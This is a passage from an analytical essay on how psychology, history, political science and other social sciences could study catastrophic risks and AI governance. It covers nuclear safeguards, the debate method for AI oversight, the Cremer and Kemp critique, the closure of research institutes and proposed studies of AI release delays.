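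Both reforms cost little compared with the disasters they were meant to prevent, which is partly why governments adopted them. Their success is weak evidence about the prospects of a rule that would cost a powerful country or company a great deal.

### Rules that allow for human weakness

Psychology contributed to the case for the locks. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how an unauthorised detonation might happen. He and his co-authors, one of whom was a psychiatrist, considered what a mentally disturbed officer might do and recommended safeguards that included coded locks. Screening could remove some unsuitable officers, but a lock would also work against those the screening missed.

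Chater and Loewenstein want psychologists to do more work of this kind. They point out that courts hear both sides, which partly compensates for people's tendency to look only for evidence for their own view. Airlines and hospitals can separate the people responsible for safety from those responsible for operations, so that nobody has to weigh a delay against a danger alone. Slovic and colleagues want a similar safeguard, a genuine non-nuclear option on every list of nuclear strikes. Legal protection for people who raise false alarms in good faith would also make people less reluctant to warn, without requiring them to be braver.

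If publication bias has exaggerated the error of judgment that such a rule is meant to correct, the rule may be a burden for decades and achieve nothing. Governments should therefore seek large replications, preferably with officials as participants, before they base a permanent procedure on a psychological finding. A cheap safeguard that is easy to reverse needs less evidence.

Psychologists can also study what makes people accept a rule. Chater and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which six players chose between two routes and could vote for a charge to reduce congestion. Many voted against the charge at first but supported it after experiencing its benefits. People tend to underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change, so a trial period may win over opponents whom arguments would not persuade.

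This may work less well for catastrophic risks, because people don't see the disasters that were prevented. Drivers can see that the road is clear, but an officer who waits for a code notices the delay and never sees the theft that the lock prevented. Even visible benefits may not secure lasting support. Chater and Loewenstein cite Canada as a place where returning carbon tax revenue to the public made the tax acceptable enough to adopt. But Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025, even though the government had returned most of the money to households.

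### When only a few people decide

Most research on nudges concerns small choices by large numbers of people, and much of it won't apply to a president or a chief executive. Defaults often work because people don't pay attention or can't be bothered to switch. A company deciding whether to release a powerful AI model has lawyers and engineers who will notice a default and change it if it is expensive. Defaults may matter more in an emergency, when a president has only minutes to respond and may accept whatever plan the military presents first.

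Small average effects are also harder to detect when one person decides. In a population of ten million, officials can count the extra people who act. If a better briefing lowered the chance that a president orders a disastrous attack by 1.4 percentage points, nobody could tell from the president's decision whether the briefing had helped. The improvement could still be worth more than any letter about taxes, but the evidence for it would have to come from simulations and exercises with experienced officials.

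Crowding out may well affect powerful people, since the policy graduates showed it too. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 might crowd out support for a law if legislators conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem. Nobody appears to have tested this. If the carbon-tax experiments are a guide, telling legislators that no court can enforce the accord would make them more willing to support a law. They would consider the accord less effective but support it about as much as before.

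Rules also work differently for powerful people, who can often change the ones that are supposed to restrain them, whereas a household cannot repeal a carbon tax. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI testing, and Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. A rule restrains such people only if somebody else can enforce it, as the members of the Montreal Protocol could by restricting trade. When there is no outside enforcer, as with a president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, much still depends on who holds the office and how good their judgment is.

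## Which disciplines have studied these risks, and how could they be combined?

Political scientists have studied nuclear war since the 1940s. Philosophers started the newer field that covers all possible causes of human extinction together. That field overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and jackva's complaint that social science is neglected applies most strongly to it.

Physicists and other scientists were among the first to warn of a man-made global catastrophe. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, describe how Manhattan Project scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Beard and Torres date the modern field to the early 2000s, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who hoped that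 technology would let people outgrow their biology began to write about what might prevent this. After 2009 effective altruism brought money and new members, most of them interested in making the far future as good as possible. More recently, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have asked how whole societies become vulnerable. Many people have worked in more than one of these traditions.

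Early work on these risks included a little social science. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited in 2008, had chapters by two economists and a sociologist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote the chapter on psychology, which reviewed the biases that might distort people's judgment of such risks. He had to rely on evidence from other subjects. In one experiment, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and only $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky could reasonably guess that people would be as insensitive to the size of a catastrophe, but the experiment didn't test this. Schubert, Caviola and Faber's experiments on extinction came eleven years after the book.

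Even then, very few people apart from Caviola and Schubert studied human behaviour from an effective altruist's perspective, according to Abby Babby's *What are the highest impact questions in the behavioral sciences?* (2021). Babby was a doctoral student in psychology at Princeton, so she knew the subject, but this was her impression rather than a count.

Excluding books, the Global Priorities Institute's final list of publications has 101 entries under philosophy, 43 under economics and 19 under psychology, with two papers listed under both philosophy and psychology. Psychology's share is about 12%, within the 5–20% that jackva thought right, but the list has no heading for history, political science or sociology. One institute cannot represent the whole field, and this one set out to study philosophy and economics.

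Grant totals are less useful. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of this research, had given $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general by December 2021. These figures show which dangers the foundation cared about, but not how much of the money went to psychologists or political scientists.

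### What AI safety wanted from social scientists

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written by two OpenAI researchers, looks like an answer to jackva's complaint. It lists experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as relevant fields. Most of the work it describes is experiments on human judgment, a narrower scope than the title suggests.

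Irving and Askell wanted to train AI systems by asking people which answers are better. Because people have biases and limited knowledge, they proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. This works only if honest arguments tend to beat dishonest ones before a human judge. AI systems were still too weak to debate in ordinary language, so people would play the debaters. In one game, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One of them lies about it, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge at the end. The honest player usually won in informal play. But in a trial with experts in computer science, the judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed her misunderstanding.

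Irving and Askell end their paper with seven questions for social scientists. Six concern the skill of individual judges or the kinds of question and debate they handle well, and one concerns how several judges could work together. None concerns how a company decides whether to build or release a system. They also announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to run the experiments. This created demand for research on people, but historians and sociologists of organisations would have found little to do.

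### Was effective altruism late on AI governance?

Some dates help test jackva's suggestion that effective altruists came late to AI governance because too few had training in policy and social science.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish their model of an AI race |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute funds a centre for AI strategy at Oxford and Cambridge |
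| 2017 | The careers charity 80,000 Hours publishes a guide to working in AI policy |
| 2018 | Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, publishes a research agenda on AI governance at Oxford |
| 2019 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opens in Washington with $55 million from Open Philanthropy |

Effective altruists were late to AI governance research by their own standards, because people in the same circles had started working on the technical safety of AI roughly a decade earlier, in about 2005. But they were early compared with almost everyone else. The European Commission did not propose its AI Act until 2021, and most governments paid little attention to catastrophic risks from AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

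Jackva's explanation has some support, because Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote the agenda that many others then followed. But he worked at an institute that Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded and led, so the philosophers had evidently accepted that the subject mattered. Political scientists elsewhere also had the relevant training, but hardly any of them wrote about catastrophic risks from AI before 2018, so training in social science was clearly not enough by itself. Before about 2012 there was also rather little to govern, because no company was close to building a powerful general system. And some people deliberately kept quiet because they feared that publicity would start a race.

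A comparison within the field is further evidence against jackva's view. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers on existential risk were often willing to stop or ban dangerous biological research, but seldom proposed the same for AI. Researchers on both risks had similar training and the same shortage of social scientists, so the shortage cannot explain the difference. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many researchers wanted advanced AI because it is central to their hopes for the future, while nobody has such hopes for more dangerous viruses. They also mention that bans in biology may have seemed more feasible.

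Still, effective altruists may have been late to consider slowing AI down, even if they were not late to study its governance. Cremer and Kemp blame *technological determinism*, the belief that useful technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides. Scholars who study the history and politics of technology mostly reject this belief, so including them might have changed what people considered possible. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed the research. That is a rather easy case, since no one had ever won a war by controlling the weather. Advanced AI is worth far more to the states and companies that would have to give it up.

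### Democratising Risk

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), criticised what they call the *techno-utopian approach* within their own field. On this view, a technologically advanced future could contain an enormous amount of value, failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

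Researchers who define a catastrophe by the future value it destroys need a theory of value to identify one, and such theories come from philosophers. Under Bostrom's original definition, extinction in a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe, and so is a fair and sustainable society that lasts for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would class the two together. They want to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of its possible causes, and to leave that study to experts on risk.

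They would also change what those people study. Existential risk researchers usually list hazards, such as engineered viruses and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Disaster specialists also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and what harm the response might do. A modest volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it hit a place that the world's shipping and communications depend on. This kind of vulnerability depends largely on institutions, so the change would create work for social scientists whatever one thinks of techno-utopianism.

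Their case for democracy is weaker. Cremer and Kemp complain that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field at its highest levels, and they want citizens' assemblies to approve its policy proposals. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group solves problems better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem is close to trivial and has little bearing on real groups. Cremer and Kemp also write that there is little public support for using nuclear weapons, but the Iran survey suggests that an assembly might be less cautious than they expect when many American soldiers are at risk. Their claim that the public does care about catastrophe is better supported, since Americans told Coleman and colleagues that the world should spend a lot on preventing extinction.

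The replies concerned both the paper and how colleagues had treated it. In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish, and over whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, answered that he was sorry about this and keen to fund critical work. Other readers objected that few researchers hold all the views the paper combines. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this and called the approach an "ideal type", an abstraction that real authors match only in part. This is a fair defence of the label, but it leaves less clear which researchers the criticism applies to.

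The field did not exclude Cremer and Kemp. A Cambridge anthology republished their paper in 2024, with a summary in which they still described the techno-utopian approach as dominant. But the anthology's own history of the field included a section on researchers who cared less about ethics and more about global systems.

### How one discipline comes to dominate

An institute can end up without historians even if nobody there looks down on them. Eva Vivalt, the economist who was running the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) when it published its 2024 agendas, explained that psychology had one because GPI had made a few hires in AI and psychology, and the new staff helped to write it. She told readers of the announcement that the agenda was meant to look forward but was also "naturally driven by the hires we already made".

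A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose that an institute starts with three philosophers and one political scientist, and that nobody leaves. The existing staff choose each newcomer, and the chance that they choose a philosopher equals the philosophers' present share of the staff. On average, philosophers keep their 75%. But the early appointments matter a great deal, and in the long run

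1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

of such institutes have more than 90% philosophers. An institute that starts with no political scientist never gets one. No one in the model thinks philosophy is more useful, so a discipline's dominance is poor evidence that it deserves to dominate. Real directors can break the pattern, as GPI's did when they hired psychologists.

Cost and time, however, favour surveys. A ten-minute online survey of 1,000 people costs perhaps $3,000 and takes a few days. Vaughan's book on the *Challenger* launch came out ten years after the accident, and the British government keeps most of its records closed for 20 years. A young researcher on a three-year contract will usually prefer the survey. This gives psychologists an advantage over historians, but it is also bad for psychology, because it encourages researchers to survey the public rather than study people in power.

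The influence of funders' preferences is harder to judge. Technology billionaires and foundations linked to effective altruism have paid for much of the field, and Cremer and Kemp's worries show that researchers think about what these funders want to hear. But researchers' fear of losing grants is not evidence that any of them did. The foundation that supported GPI also gave $55 million to a policy research centre in Washington, so its staff had some interest in institutions.

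### After GPI

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and gave no reason in its closing statement. In the 2024 thread, a reader had asked how the institute could broaden its agenda with what looked like less money. Vivalt, who was already leaving for personal reasons, said this impression was misleading because GPI had several funders and grants could cover many years, but she agreed that money was less readily available than before. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe had written his agenda, had closed in April 2024 after a long conflict with the university.

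By 2026, Oxford had lost both institutes. Caviola had moved to Cambridge, where CSER continued. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's programme, had been independent since 2021. Other work went on in ordinary university departments, government institutes and AI companies. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, remained an important funder. Vivalt had expected some of this dispersal. She described GPI's psychology and economics as "stubs", with most of the research it supported done elsewhere, and thought a successful field would naturally spread to other universities.

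That may help the neglected disciplines, because history departments hire historians regardless of what effective altruists think of them. It may also make joint work harder, because young political scientists get permanent posts by publishing in political science journals, and a paper with four co-authors from other fields may count for little.

### Should anyone study human judgment at all?

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and reasoning tools, also objected in the same thread. He thought that GPI's psychology agenda and part of its economics agenda paid too much attention to improving human judgment, when improving AI judgment was more urgent and more tractable. He argued that teaching people a subject like Bayesian statistics is extremely expensive because each person has to learn it from scratch, while a company can improve an AI model once and reach everyone who uses it. He added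 that AI systems are easier to study than people. Gooen expected AI to improve human reasoning more than anything else would over the next twenty years or so. Vivalt replied that his objection could well have some merit.

Gooen is probably right about the cost. But better advice helps only when ignorance is the obstacle. The health ministers in the invented example, who had no money for masks, would have gained nothing from a brilliant adviser, human or artificial. If every government consults the same model, they may also all make the same mistake at once. Gooen admits that somebody has to get AI companies to adopt good practices, and thinks this will often be easier than training people. Research on how companies behave would have to test that claim. And if people's judgments help to train the models, as Irving and Askell proposed, human biases remain part of the problem.

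### One question for five disciplines

Yang and Sandberg suggest that researchers could unite around *collective intelligence*, which means how a group combines information that its members hold separately. Biologists, computer scientists and social scientists already study it, in fish, robots and elections. The minority in the field who study collective decisions usually use game theory, which tends to assume a few kinds of player and fixed rules. Yang and Sandberg consider collective intelligence broader, but they define the problem as reaching common goals, which suits a panel of scientific advisers much better than two AI companies that each want to win.

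A shared question may be a better way to combine these disciplines than a shared theory. One suitable question is why an AI company delays a release. It is important and narrow enough to answer, and the accounts of the 2026 decisions all differ on it.

The researchers would first define a delay, for example as a release at least two weeks after the date in the company's own plan. They would include every planned release, delayed or not, at, say, five companies over three years. If they studied only delays, they would repeat Janis's mistake with groupthink, because the same worries might have been present before releases that went ahead on time. All five researchers would write down their predictions before collecting any data.

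The historian would first reconstruct earlier delays, so that the others know who really decides. Such records are sometimes available; company emails from OpenAI's early years, for example, became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. The political scientist and the economist would then describe the situation before each new decision, while nobody knows the result. The psychologist would ask the decision-makers for sealed estimates shortly before they meet, because people who have already delayed a model tend to remember having been worried. The organisational sociologist would be inside the company throughout and interview junior engineers as well as executives.

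| Researcher | What they would collect | What would favour their account |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | Dated plans, messages and minutes | An earlier promise or an accident of timing explains a delay better than conditions on the day |
| Political scientist | Who can block a release, and what governments demand | Similar evidence of danger stops a release only where somebody can block it |
| Economist | Lost revenue and the company's lead over its rivals | Companies delay when waiting is cheap, whoever is in charge |
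| Organisational sociologist | How staff discuss and classify warnings | A warning that stops one company counts as normal at another |
| Psychologist | Private estimates of the danger and of the blame for a mistake | Leaders in the same situation decide differently because their estimates differ |

Suppose the study covers 40 planned releases, ten in each of four situations, with these invented results:

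| Releases delayed | Waiting is cheap | Waiting is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are privately worried | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Leaders are not worried | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Worry adds five delays when leaders have little to lose by waiting, but only one when they have a lot to lose. An economist who ignored the leaders' beliefs would miss this pattern, and so would a psychologist who ignored what they stood to lose. But the samples are small. Even a difference as large as seven delays versus two out of ten would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the leading companies release too few models to make the samples much larger.

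That is the main reason to combine the disciplines here. If the minutes show that a worried executive argued for a delay and dropped it when a rival announced a launch, this one case supports the interaction in a way that another row of figures could not. The historian can also check whether a company's stated reason existed before its decision. Anthropic's references to competition in February 2026 would mean more if internal messages from the previous autumn gave the same reason than if a press officer had added it at the end.

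Access would be the hardest part. Companies have little reason to let a sociologist watch them argue about danger. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could keep some of these records, if their contracts let them publish after a year or two. A company that knows it is being watched may also behave more carefully, which would make delays look more common than they are.

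### Varying the rules

Observing decisions cannot show what would have happened under different rules. Most of the experiments on officials described so far changed the wording of a question or the facts of a case, but did not include the institution in which officials make decisions. Researchers could instead give all participants the same facts and vary who has to consent to a decision.

Wargames are one way to do this. The players take the roles of governments or companies and deal with one another's decisions for several hours. CSER offers one called *Intelligence Rising*, a strategic simulation of possible futures with AI. Most wargames are for training or exploring ideas, and a single session proves little because the outcome depends so much on who plays. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues turned a wargame into an experiment by running the same nuclear crisis many times and varying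 whether cyberattacks could threaten the teams' nuclear command systems.

The same method could test rules on AI. Each team would play the leaders of a company whose AI model has failed a safety test. In half of the teams the chief executive would decide alone whether to release it, and in the other half the head of safety would also have to agree to a release. If the rule raised the share of teams that delay from 30% to 60%, the researchers would need about 84 teams of five, or 420 players, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The central question in the dispute is whether the rule matters more under a reckless chief executive, and they would need about four times as many teams to detect an interaction of the same size.

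AI players would be cheaper than people, but they may miss important influences on human decisions. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often made the same choices as the experts. But telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions, so the models could not be used to measure the effect of temperament. Newer models may do better.

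Researchers can also test different rules on real officials if the stakes are low enough. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues persuaded the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, to change who had authority over routine purchases by about 600 procurement officers. Officers chosen at random needed less approval from the auditors who monitored them, and they paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. The gain was larger where the auditor had tended to delay approvals, so the value of the rule depended partly on the auditor. A ministry could randomly vary who must approve minor exemptions from laboratory safety rules, and compare both the decisions and the people who made them, although no government will assign authority over nuclear weapons this way.
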